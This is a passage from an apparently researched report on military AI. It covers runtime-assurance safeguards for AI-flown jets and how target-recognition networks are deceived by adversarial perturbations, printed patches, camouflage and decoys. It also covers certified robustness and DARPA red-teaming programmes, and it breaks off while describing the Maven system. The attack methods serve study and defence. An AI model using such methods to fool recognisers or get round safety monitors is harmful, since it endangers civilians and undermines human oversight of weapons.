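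An experiment in *BVR Sim* (2026) suggests how much depends on that lower layer. The researchers trained a policy to fly a simulated F-16 against one opponent, then had it fly four other types of aircraft. The low-level controller used either settings for the aircraft being flown or the F-16's settings. Each figure is the share of 960 fights that the policy won.

| Aircraft | Controller set for this aircraft | Controller set for the F-16 |
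|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

With the wrong settings, the same tactics went from winning four fights in five to winning none in the F-22. Training on all five aircraft raised the average win rate from 47% to 55% when the settings were right, but the rate was only 29% when every aircraft used the F-16's settings, so varied training did not make up for a badly matched controller. The fights were simulated against an opponent that followed fixed rules, so the figures indicate where transfer can fail rather than how often it would fail in real jets.

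### Adding real sensors

The ACE flights left out most of the perception step. Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent received the opponent's state as data instead of having to sense it. That data might be fewer than 100 numbers, whereas a fighter's sensors can produce megabits every second. Search, an Air Force test pilot, writes that radar warning receivers report threats that are not there, infrared cameras lose aircraft that stand out poorly against the sky, and a jet's position error can grow by 0.8 nautical miles every hour without GPS.

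In April 2026 the Air Force began to fill this gap with a test programme called HAVE HEAT. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades, aligns human researchers*, describes an agent using live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights. This is an advance on giving the agent the opponent's position, though the company does not say how many attempts failed. The T-38 was also the designated target, so the agent did not have to work out whether it was an enemy or an airliner.

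Another series of X-62A tests, Have Remy, used agents trained to evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, the team wanted to know whether its method let agents move successfully from simulation to real flight, and agreed that it did. Lockheed Martin told The Aviationist (2026) that engineers could update the software within hours using what they learned from a flight. Like the correction of the walking robot's simulator, these updates depend on data from the real conditions.

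The X-62A is a single, hand-built aircraft, but in July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard-fleet F-16, fitted with a kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot stays on board and can take control with a switch. The next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use these jets to test several agents together for combat beyond visual range, where the opponent is visible only through sensors. The programme's outgoing manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how such software would perform in war.

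### A safeguard that does not change with the agent

The Air Force could fly software that changed almost daily because it did not rely on that software for safety. The X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that disconnects an experiment if it breaks a limit, after which the jet handles like a normal F-16 again. The Air Current says the system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. It stayed the same when the jet received new computers for machine learning in 2022. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the system lets a team fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours.

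Updating the agent weakens earlier evidence about how well it fights, but earlier tests of the safety trips remain valid as long as the trips work whatever the agent commands.

Engineers can hardly test the agent itself enough to know that it is safe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. When the ACE dogfights became public in 2024, the commandant of the Air Force's test pilot school said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical use.

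Runtime assurance can intervene abruptly or gradually. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system takes over when it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. This works well for saving a pilot who has lost consciousness, but repeated takeovers would interrupt a dogfight flown close to the limits. A filter instead adjusts commands only as much as safety requires. Guardrails, which the Air Force tested on the X-62A in September 2024, is such a filter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes its mathematics.

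### Safe sets and forward invariance

Let $x$ be the aircraft's state, which includes its position, altitude, angles and rate of roll. Engineers write a limit as a function $h(x)$ that must not fall below zero. For a floor of 18,700 feet and an altitude of $H$,

$$h(x) = H - 18{,}700 \geq 0$$

Meeting this condition now is not enough, because a jet at 18,800 feet in a steep dive is still above the floor but cannot avoid going through it. A safe set, $S$, therefore contains only states from which the aircraft can still keep within its limits. $S$ is forward invariant under a controller if an aircraft that starts in $S$ never leaves it:

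$$x(0) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in S \quad \text{for all } t \geq 0$$

Control barrier functions are a standard way to achieve this. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) gives the condition as $\dot{h} \geq -\alpha(h)$, where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. With $\alpha(h) = 0.1h$ per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 100 feet per second. At 100 feet above the floor, the limit is 10 feet per second, and at the floor the aircraft may not descend at all. The margin can shrink towards zero but never become negative, since $h(t) \geq h(0)e^{-0.1t}$.

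A real jet may be unable to slow its descent as quickly as the condition requires. Molnar and colleagues warn that if engineers simply cut the filter's commands down to what the aircraft can do, the formal guarantee is lost. Guardrails deals with this through a backup manoeuvre that the jet can perform, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. From the current state, the software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the manoeuvre began at once, and calculates

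$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{ h_b(\varphi_b(T,x)),\; \min_{0 \leq \theta \leq T} h(\varphi_b(\theta,x)) \right\}$$

Here $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the manoeuvre. The first term in the brackets, $h_b$, checks that within $T$ seconds the jet reaches a condition in which the backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The second term is the smallest margin during the manoeuvre. The safe set consists of all states with $h_I(x) \geq 0$.

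Guardrails then mixes the command that the pilot or agent wants, $k_d$, with the backup command, $k_b$:

$$k = (1-\lambda)k_d + \lambda k_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max\{0,\,h_I(x)\}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how close to the limit the backup takes effect. Far from the limit, $\lambda$ is almost 0 and the pilot has control. At the edge of the safe set, $h_I = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, so the jet follows only the backup command.

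The state changes continuously, so the jet cannot leave the safe set without passing through that edge. There it performs the backup manoeuvre, which by construction keeps it in the set. This argument doesn't depend on whether the command $k_d$ comes from a test pilot, a well-trained network or a network not trained on such weather. The proof therefore still holds when a distribution shift ruins the agent's tactics.

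### The altitude floor, worked through

Suppose a jet is flying at 710 feet per second with its nose 16 degrees below the horizon. To keep the arithmetic short, let the backup manoeuvre be a wings-level pull at a load factor of $N = 2$ until the jet is level. The load factor is the force the pilot feels, in multiples of normal weight (g). In the simplified model that Guardrails uses, with the delay in the controls ignored, the height lost in the pull is

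$$\Delta H = \frac{V^2}{g} \ln\frac{N - \cos\theta}{N - 1}$$

where $V$ is the speed, $\theta$ the dive angle and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. This gives about 600 feet. Suppose also that the pilot keeps pushing the nose down with a command of 0.5 g, that $\beta$ is 0.005 per foot, and that the dive is equally steep at each of these altitudes. (All the numbers except the floor are invented.)

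| Altitude | Lowest point if the backup starts now | Margin $h_I$ | $\lambda$ | Blended command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,700 feet | 19,100 feet | 400 feet | 0.14 | 0.7 g |
| 19,400 feet | 18,800 feet | 100 feet | 0.61 | 1.4 g |
| 19,300 feet | 18,700 feet | 0 | 1 | 2 g |

At 19,700 feet the pilot is still mostly in control and the dive gets steeper. At 19,400 feet the blended command is already pulling the nose up, although the pilot is still pushing down. If the jet reached 19,300 feet in the same dive, the backup would have full control and would level the jet off 600 feet lower, at the 18,700-foot floor. The earlier blending would probably have made the dive shallower before then.

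### The flight tests of September 2024

Guardrails flew on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. Over five flights, the team carried out 14 planned trials, called test points, and counted all of them as passed. A human pilot tried to break the limits, which covered load factor, altitude, a geofence (a boundary on the map), and combinations of these.

In the altitude test, the jet started just under 21,000 feet, with a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then to dive through the floor, but the jet stayed between them. $\lambda$ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. Near the floor, the jet bobbed up and down as the pilot's pushes alternated with the filter's corrections. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more authority, but they preferred to leave more with the pilot. They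 also found that the filter began to intervene rather far from the floor, which would be a disadvantage in a dogfight.

In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying alongside the boundary, then held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side. In a ten-minute test of several limits at once, the pilot repeatedly tried to break them, and the jet stayed above the altitude floor and inside the geofence throughout.

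Fourteen passes would be weak evidence without the mathematical proof. Even if the trials had been a random sample of the conditions in which the jet will fly, they would show with 95% confidence only that the filter fails in fewer than about 19% of such trials. They do show that the filter works on a full-size jet with real delays and a hostile pilot, which simulations could not establish. Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as suitable for AI agents too, but a human gave all the commands it filtered in these flights. The proof covers commands from either source, but an agent could change its commands much faster than a pilot, which might expose delays that the model leaves out.

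The Air Force continued this line of work in April 2026 with a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS. Kohler reports that the programme tested enhanced safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits the user sets, and put another company's agent on the X-62A.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The theorem guarantees the safety of the model aircraft, so the guarantee covers the real jet only as far as the jet behaves like the model. Guardrails treats the jet as a point mass with no angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and no sideslip. It represents the response to each command as a simple delay and does not model changes in airspeed. The jet lost speed rapidly in some test flights, and Singletary and colleagues suggest limiting angle of attack and pitch to prevent this. A jet that has lost too much speed may be unable to pull as hard as the backup manoeuvre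 requires.

The model also ignores wind. Suppose a jet at 710 feet per second banks at 60 degrees to turn away from a geofence. It needs about 20 seconds to turn through 90 degrees and fly parallel to the boundary. A 50-knot wind blowing towards the boundary would carry the jet roughly 1,700 feet in that time, so a turn that stays inside the geofence in the model could cross it in reality.

The load-factor tests showed a small error of this kind. Guardrails kept its commands between the limits of 0.2 and 4 g, but in trials that the team counted as passed, the load measured on the jet went outside those limits by fractions of a g. The real controls respond in a more complicated way than the simple delay assumed in the model. The overshoots seem to have done no harm, and a wider margin or a better model could remove them.

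The proof also assumes that the measured state is correct. If the altimeter read 300 feet too high, the jet could level off at 18,400 feet while the software calculated a margin of zero. Jamming or false GPS signals could cause a similar error at a geofence.

Singletary and colleagues defend the simplified model by noting that similar filters have kept drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots safe with even cruder models. This defence is reasonable for an aircraft flying well within its abilities. Engineers can often limit how wrong the model and the instruments might be, then raise the software's altitude floor to allow for the error. If altitude errors never exceed 300 feet, for example, a software floor of 19,000 feet protects a real floor of 18,700 feet, but testing has to establish the 300-foot limit. Hobbs and colleagues, planning a formation flight with a learned controller and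 runtime assurance, also made the conditions easier by requiring daylight, good visibility and no nearby traffic except a camera aircraft.

### Why the method does not extend to civilian status

The guarantee works for altitude because an altimeter measures it to within a known error, the limit is a simple inequality, and well-tested equations predict how altitude will change over the next few seconds. The jet also has a manoeuvre that keeps it safe. A weapon choosing a target can often hold fire, which is the equivalent of that manoeuvre, but it has no measurable $h(x)$ to trigger holding fire.

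If $h$ were defined as $+1$ for a lawful target and $-1$ for a protected person, no sensor would measure it. No equation would predict it either, because a truck's legal status can change while its position and appearance stay the same. A margin for error, such as 300 feet, would not help because legal status is not a distance.

Engineers could instead set $h(x) = s(x) - 0.99$, where $s(x)$ is the recogniser's score for the class "military". Runtime assurance could then ensure that the weapon never fires when the score is below 0.99, but it would not ensure that the target is military. After a distribution shift, a network can give a civilian vehicle a score of 0.995, and a correctly working safeguard would allow the attack.

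The ACE programme tested what the Pentagon called "ethical requirements", which DefenseScoop quotes as combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. A speaker in DARPA's video about the programme said the agents broke none of the training rules. Following these rules matters for the pilots' safety, but software can check such rules largely from positions, distances and lines of fire. They do not require an agent to determine who is a civilian, and neither did the dogfights, which involved one known opponent in controlled airspace.

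Rules about location can still protect civilians. Engineers could confine an armed drone to an area that civilians have left, or forbid it to release a weapon within 500 metres of any hospital on a list. Runtime assurance suits such rules well, because the drone can calculate its distance from a set of coordinates. But if a hospital has moved its patients to another building and nobody has updated the list, the drone can obey the rule and still hit them.

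## Deliberate deception of target recognition

A drone that obeys every rule about hospitals and boundaries still has to recognise its targets, and an enemy can change how things look to make it fail. DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), announced in 2019, looked for defences against such deception. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), announced in 2025, pays teams to attack military AI in field exercises.

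DARPA introduced its GARD programme with the example of an altered stop sign that any driver would still have read correctly but a self-driving car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Researchers had already proposed dozens of attacks and defences, but according to DARPA's *GARD*, the defences tended to work only against particular attacks. The programme aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack, and more realistic tests. It produced Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers can run a defence against known attacks in different scenarios, and APRICOT, a set of images for studying printed patches. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed GARD's defensive tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

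### Why an enemy is worse than bad weather

A recogniser's tested error rate may no longer hold once an enemy learns what causes the errors. Natural conditions such as snow do not depend on which network a drone carries, so a recogniser that misses 1 tank in 1,000 under certain conditions will go on missing about 1 in 1,000 while those conditions last. But if the enemy discovers that the missed tanks all had netting draped over the turret in a certain way, it can drape every tank like that. The share of missed tanks may then approach 100%, even though the original test was accurate and the network has not changed.

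Test accuracy is an average over images. Against an enemy who can make any change $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$, the relevant error rate is

$$\Pr_P[\,f(x+\delta) \neq y \ \text{ for at least one } \delta \in \Delta\,]$$

A low average error does not usefully limit this number, because the images a network gets wrong can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every image it gets right.

A simple recogniser shows why deliberate changes to an image can be more effective than random ones. Suppose it multiplies each of an image's $d$ brightness values by a weight, adds up the results and answers "tank" if the total is above zero. Suppose also that the weights all have the same size $w$, some positive and some negative, and that each brightness value changes by $\varepsilon$, up or down. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the total typically moves by about $\varepsilon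 w \sqrt{d}$. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change lower the total, which then falls by $\varepsilon w d$, or $\sqrt{d}$ times as much. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 brightness values, so the factor is about 388.

Real networks are more complicated, but this is one common explanation of why changes too small to see can fool them. It also means a recogniser that copes well with heavy sensor noise may have almost no resistance to a deliberate change of the same size.

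### Altered images, patches, camouflage and decoys

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, but an attacker can increase that error by changing the image. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) sorts such attackers by what they know about the network. Some have the whole network. Others have only enough data to train a substitute, and hope that images that fool the substitute also fool the original. The least informed can only submit images to the network and see its outputs.

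Armies keep their networks secret, but secrecy gives only partial protection. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested existing attacks by an attacker who has neither the enemy's radar recogniser nor any real radar images. The attacker has only simulated images of its own vehicles, which an army can make because it knows those vehicles well. The attacks succeeded about 40% of the time against recognisers trained on real images, compared with about 80% when the attacker also had real images. These attacks altered image files, whereas an army in the field would normally have to alter the radar echoes, which requires detailed knowledge of the radar and its viewing angle.

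An attacker who uses a printed patch doesn't need to tamper with an image file, because the misleading pattern is already on the object when the camera records it. Gupta and Passerone report that patches are among the most widely used physical attacks on computer vision. People can see the patch, but this matters little if nobody is watching the drone's video. The pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, so a patch that succeeds in a laboratory may fail on a moving truck.

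Defenders can use camouflage and decoys without knowing anything about the network. Ordinary branches and netting were among the covers that confused Stein and colleagues' vehicle detector. Camouflage mostly causes missed targets, while a decoy causes a false alarm and may lead the attacker to waste a missile.

Neither of these errors necessarily harms civilians. The direct danger to them comes from an enemy who makes a protected building or vehicle look military in order to draw fire onto it. An indirect danger is probably more common. An army whose weapons keep failing to recognise disguised tanks may loosen its recogniser's criteria, and the recogniser would then accept more tractors and buses as targets.

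### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks while it learns. For each training image, a program searches for the change within a set limit that most increases the network's error. It then adjusts the network to give the right answer on the changed image. Written as one formula, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

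where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $L$ for its error on one image and $\varepsilon$ for the limit on the change. The minimum is ordinary training, and the maximum represents the attacker.

In adversarial training, the program searches for the worst change to each input but may miss it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) called this method the most successful of the defences that lack a proof, but warned that a good result shows only that one attack failed. Stronger attacks had already broken many defences that looked sound when proposed.

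Networks that resist attacks better tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. This is partly because they learn to ignore faint details, such as fine texture, that an attacker can easily change but that also help to identify ordinary objects.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raises the error rate on ordinary images from 10% to 15% but lowers it on attacked images from 100% to 40%. It then reduces total errors only if more than about 8% of images are under attack. Even above that level, it could put civilians at greater risk if the extra errors on ordinary images are mostly false alarms and the attacks it defeats would mostly have hidden tanks.

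Adversarial training sometimes improves accuracy instead of reducing it. It made Camus and colleagues' radar recognisers more accurate on real images, probably because the faint details in the simulated training images were often wrong and the networks did better without them. An army that expects the field to differ from its training data may therefore gain from adversarial training even if no enemy tries to deceive its recognisers.

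The standard attacks used to train and test robust image classifiers still make only very small changes to an image. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used 21 robust classifiers, four to generate its test images and 17 others for comparison. The four were trained against changes of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, and the others came from a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under attacks of the same size. A person would hardly notice such a change. Robust networks do not necessarily sort images as people do, so resistance to these attacks is weak evidence that a network would recognise a tank under a tarpaulin the way a soldier might.

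### What randomised smoothing certifies

Certified robustness methods use a mathematical proof, rather than a search for attacks, to show that no alteration of the input up to a stated size can change the output. In 2019, randomised smoothing was the only such method anyone had made work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

The method builds a new recogniser $g$ from an ordinary network $f$. To classify an image $x$, a program makes many copies of it, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every brightness value in each copy, and runs the copies through $f$. The most common result is the answer $g(x)$. Brightness is measured on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

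Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the most common answer, say "tank", on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up, say "bulldozer". The size of a change, $\|\delta\|$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the brightness values. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ still answers "tank" after any change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

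Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The proof uses the worst network that would produce these two probabilities.

1. A change $\delta$ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The answer "tank" loses most if $f$ gives it only on the side of the cloud that faces away from the move. The worst network therefore answers "tank" everywhere behind a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$.
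2. Measured in the direction of $\delta$, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. For the region behind the boundary to contain a share $p_A$ of the copies, the boundary must be at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$.
3. After the move, the boundary is closer to the centre by $\|\delta\|$. The probability of "tank" falls to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$.
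4. By the same reasoning, the probability of "bulldozer" can rise to at most $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$.
5. "Tank" stays ahead as long as the first of these is larger than the second. Since $\Phi$ always increases, this means $\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma > \Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|/\sigma$, and solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives $\|\delta\| < R$.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, and the network answers "tank" on 90% of the noisy copies and "bulldozer" on 5%. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.90) = 1.28$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.05) = -1.64$, and

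$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73$$

An attacker could use up this allowance by changing one brightness value by about 186 levels out of 255, 1,000 values by about 6 levels each, or all 150,528 values of a standard image by less than half a level each.

The proof makes no assumptions about how $f$ works, so it applies to networks of any size. But it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and a wrong answer can also have a large radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the recogniser classifies correctly with at least a given radius.

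Certification also takes time. A program has to estimate $p_A$ from samples, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. They could classify an image without certifying a radius from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds. Faster computers help, but a drone in a dive would probably have to use the quicker method. Developers would then have certified radii only for their own test images.

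### Certified accuracy in 2019 and 2025

Certified accuracy has improved considerably since 2019. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) remove the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, a network that learns to clean up noisy images. The cleaned copies differ slightly from real photographs, which is a covariate shift, so the researchers train the recogniser on the cleaned copies that confuse it most.

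| Radius | Certified accuracy, Cohen and colleagues | Certified accuracy, Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The newer figures come from only 100 images, so the 64% could be off by about nine points either way, but the improvement is too large to be chance. Larger radii still reduce accuracy on unaltered images, because they need stronger noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues' recogniser classified 79% of these images correctly with the settings for radii up to 1.5, and 68% with the settings for larger radii.

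Even a radius of 3.0, the largest in the table, is small compared with the attacks that researchers use to test networks without proofs. If every value in a standard image changes by 4 levels out of 255, a person could easily overlook the difference, but the total change has a size of about 6.1, twice that radius.

### Why the guarantee does not cover a tarpaulin

Suppose a tank fills a tenth of a standard image, which gives it about 15,000 brightness values. A tarpaulin that changes each value by 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1 produces a change of size

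$$0.3 \times \sqrt{15{,}000} \approx 37$$

That is about 50 times the radius in the worked example and 12 times the largest in the table. Even a new coat of paint that changed each value by 10 levels out of 255 would have a size of 4.8, well outside the guarantee.

Higher-resolution cameras would not close the gap. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate stronger noise, which allows a larger certified radius. But doubling an image's width and height also gives the tarpaulin four times as many pixels, which doubles the size of the change it makes to the image, about as much as the radius grows. A better proof would not enlarge the radius either, because they also showed that $R$ is the largest radius that can be guaranteed when $p_A$ and $p_B$ are all one knows about the network.

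The guarantee doesn't cover decoys, for a different reason. An inflatable tank is a new object, not a slight change to the image of the empty field where it stands. The recogniser may label 99% of the noisy copies of its image "tank" and so give the wrong answer a large radius. The guarantee also doesn't cover innocent changes, such as sheeting that someone puts around a propane tank.

Engineers can try to prove guarantees for other kinds of change, and Cohen and colleagues expected different kinds of noise to provide some. But every such proof needs a mathematical description of the changes it covers, and nobody has one for everything soldiers might put on a vehicle. Certified robustness is more useful where an attacker is limited to small changes, for example if someone has broken into a data link and has to keep the people watching the video from noticing.

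### Tyres on Russian bombers

In 2023, satellites photographed Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2 air base with car tyres spread over their wings. Some missiles that Ukraine uses, such as the British-French Storm Shadow, carry an infrared camera and compare its images with stored images of the target. The tyres were probably meant to disrupt this comparison by breaking up the aircraft's shape, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac, probably to draw missiles away from the real ones.

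Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported this explanation in 2024, saying that many computer vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. DroneXL (2024) cites a Barents Observer report of up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95s at another base, Olenya in the Arctic.

The tyres are well documented, and a senior American official has confirmed that such a trick can work on software, but it is unclear whether they ever saved an aircraft. The War Zone wrote when the tyres first appeared that their effectiveness was unknown. The defence publisher Janes identified four destroyed Tu-95s at Olenya in radar images taken two days after a Ukrainian raid on 1 June 2025, but the raid did not settle the question because the attackers did not depend on image matching. According to American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web Upended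 Traditional Rules of War* (2025), the raid used remote-controlled drones with operators miles away, and a human operator can recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

Moore was more concerned about speed. Soldiers who notice the tyres could label new pictures and have the model retrained, but if that takes six months, the defender can put something else on the wings the next day. The attacker has to collect new images, then retrain and test the model, to counter a disguise that the defender can make from old tyres in an afternoon.

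### Marines in a cardboard box

The second example comes from Squad X, a DARPA programme that gave infantry squads robots and sensors. Phil Root, who managed it, told the story to Paul Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. Marines spent six days walking around in front of a system that was learning to detect people. On the seventh day, they tried to reach and touch it without being detected.

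All eight Marines approached the system without being caught. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of himself. They had no special equipment and needed no access to the software. If the eight attempts were independent, they show with 95% confidence that the system would have caught fewer than about 31% of such approaches. Some of the Marines moved in pairs, so the evidence is a little weaker.

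The story rests on Root's account. DARPA confirms that Root ran the Squad X programme, which held a field test with Marines in California in 2019, but its report does not describe the disguises. Root's account is credible because he was describing a failure in his own programme. Scharre cautioned that the episode did not show what AI could do by 2023, and today's detectors are trained on far more varied images than those from six days of Marines walking. But detectors can still fail when people do things that the training left out, as the Marines did.

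In this test, a person the detector missed was a threat to the machine's own side. The same error would endanger civilians if a weapon used a person detector to hold fire whenever someone was near the target. Civilians under fire crawl, crouch behind walls and pull blankets over themselves, and a detector trained mainly on people walking could miss them even if no one is trying to deceive it.

### Several sensors and their shared errors

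Tyres do little to hide a bomber from radar, so an obvious remedy is to combine several kinds of sensor. Suppose a camera and a thermal sensor each misidentify 10% of objects. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same object only 1% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$ and each sensor has an error rate of $p$, the share is

$$\Pr[\text{both wrong}] = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

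A correlation of 0.5 raises it from 1% to 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second sensor adds nothing.

Errors become correlated when one cause affects both sensors. A thick cover can hide a vehicle's colours and its heat, and armies already buy multi-spectral camouflage for this purpose. Gaps in the training data can have the same effect. If neither the camera's network nor the thermal sensor's network was trained on a certain type of field ambulance, both may label it as the armoured vehicle it most resembles. The sensors may also share a GPS receiver or a final network that combines their outputs, and a fault in either affects the whole system. The Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile in 2003 had separate radars but used the same classification rules.

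An enemy also looks for conditions in which all the sensors fail together. Two sensors might err independently in every trial on a test range but make highly correlated errors in war, because the enemy has kept only the disguises that fool both. Correlation measured on a range, like accuracy measured there, may therefore not hold in war.

Extra sensors still make deception more expensive. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough and that a decoy must mimic a real jet's signature and daily activity (quoted in The War Zone). A decoy that needs a heater, metal parts and a ground crew costs far more than a painted silhouette, so an army can afford fewer of them.

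How well multiple sensors protect civilians depends on the rule for combining their results. If a weapon attacks only when all its sensors indicate a target, an enemy can hide a tank by fooling any one of them, but must fool them all to draw fire onto a bus. If one positive result is enough, the reverse is true. A designer who wants to protect civilians should require all the sensors to agree before an attack and let any sensor that detects a bystander stop it, although the weapon would then miss more targets.

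No rule for combining sensors helps determine whether a target is lawful. If every sensor identifies a vehicle as a pickup truck, the operators will be more confident that it is one, but they will know no more about whether it is carrying shells or a family.

### SABER's attacks on working machines

Most evidence about deliberate attacks comes from laboratories, where researchers control the lighting and often have full access to the network. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to military systems therefore "remain largely unknown". There is no public proof that the Russian tyres worked, so they hardly contradict this. If patches are less reliable on real battlefields than in laboratories, some fears about them may be exaggerated.

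DARPA's SABER programme is meant to build a red team, a group that tests military AI by playing the enemy. The agency's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes SABER as a 24-month programme in four stages. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that the team will attack self-driving ground vehicles in the second stage and drones in the third. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told the magazine that research has concentrated too much on the model itself. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the training data or the links between components.

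The rules in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) address several weaknesses of laboratory studies. The red team's access will range from full knowledge of the system to almost none, which should show how much secrecy protects it. The team must consider several sensors at once, including cameras and laser scanners on the ground vehicle and ordinary and thermal cameras on the drone. DARPA will also judge the team by how much it degrades the decisions of the person supervising the machine.

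The work is still early. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract awarded in February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. SABER looks for weaknesses and leaves defences to others, although the red team will share its findings with the system's operators. DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may learn little about which attacks succeeded.

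A successful attack would prove that a weakness exists and indicate how much knowledge and effort it takes to exploit. A failed attack would be much weaker evidence of safety, because it would show only that this team did not find a weakness in the days it had. Squad X's detector might have passed a test by specialists using printed patches and still have missed two Marines hiding under a box.

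## Maven target recognition and the strike on the Minab school

An attack can hit the wrong building even when nobody has disguised anything. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile that was almost certainly American destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The US military's target database still listed the building as part of the naval base next door. American planners were using the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps people choose targets, but it is unclear from the public evidence what part it played in this strike.

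### What Maven does and where people decide

The Pentagon started Project Maven around 2017 to detect objects in drone video. A week into its first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The Maven Smart System, built by the American data company Palantir, does much more than detect objects. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises. Using it, the corps matched the best artillery efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers.

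Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) and Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which draws on a talk by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, describe roughly this sequence:

1. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one map.
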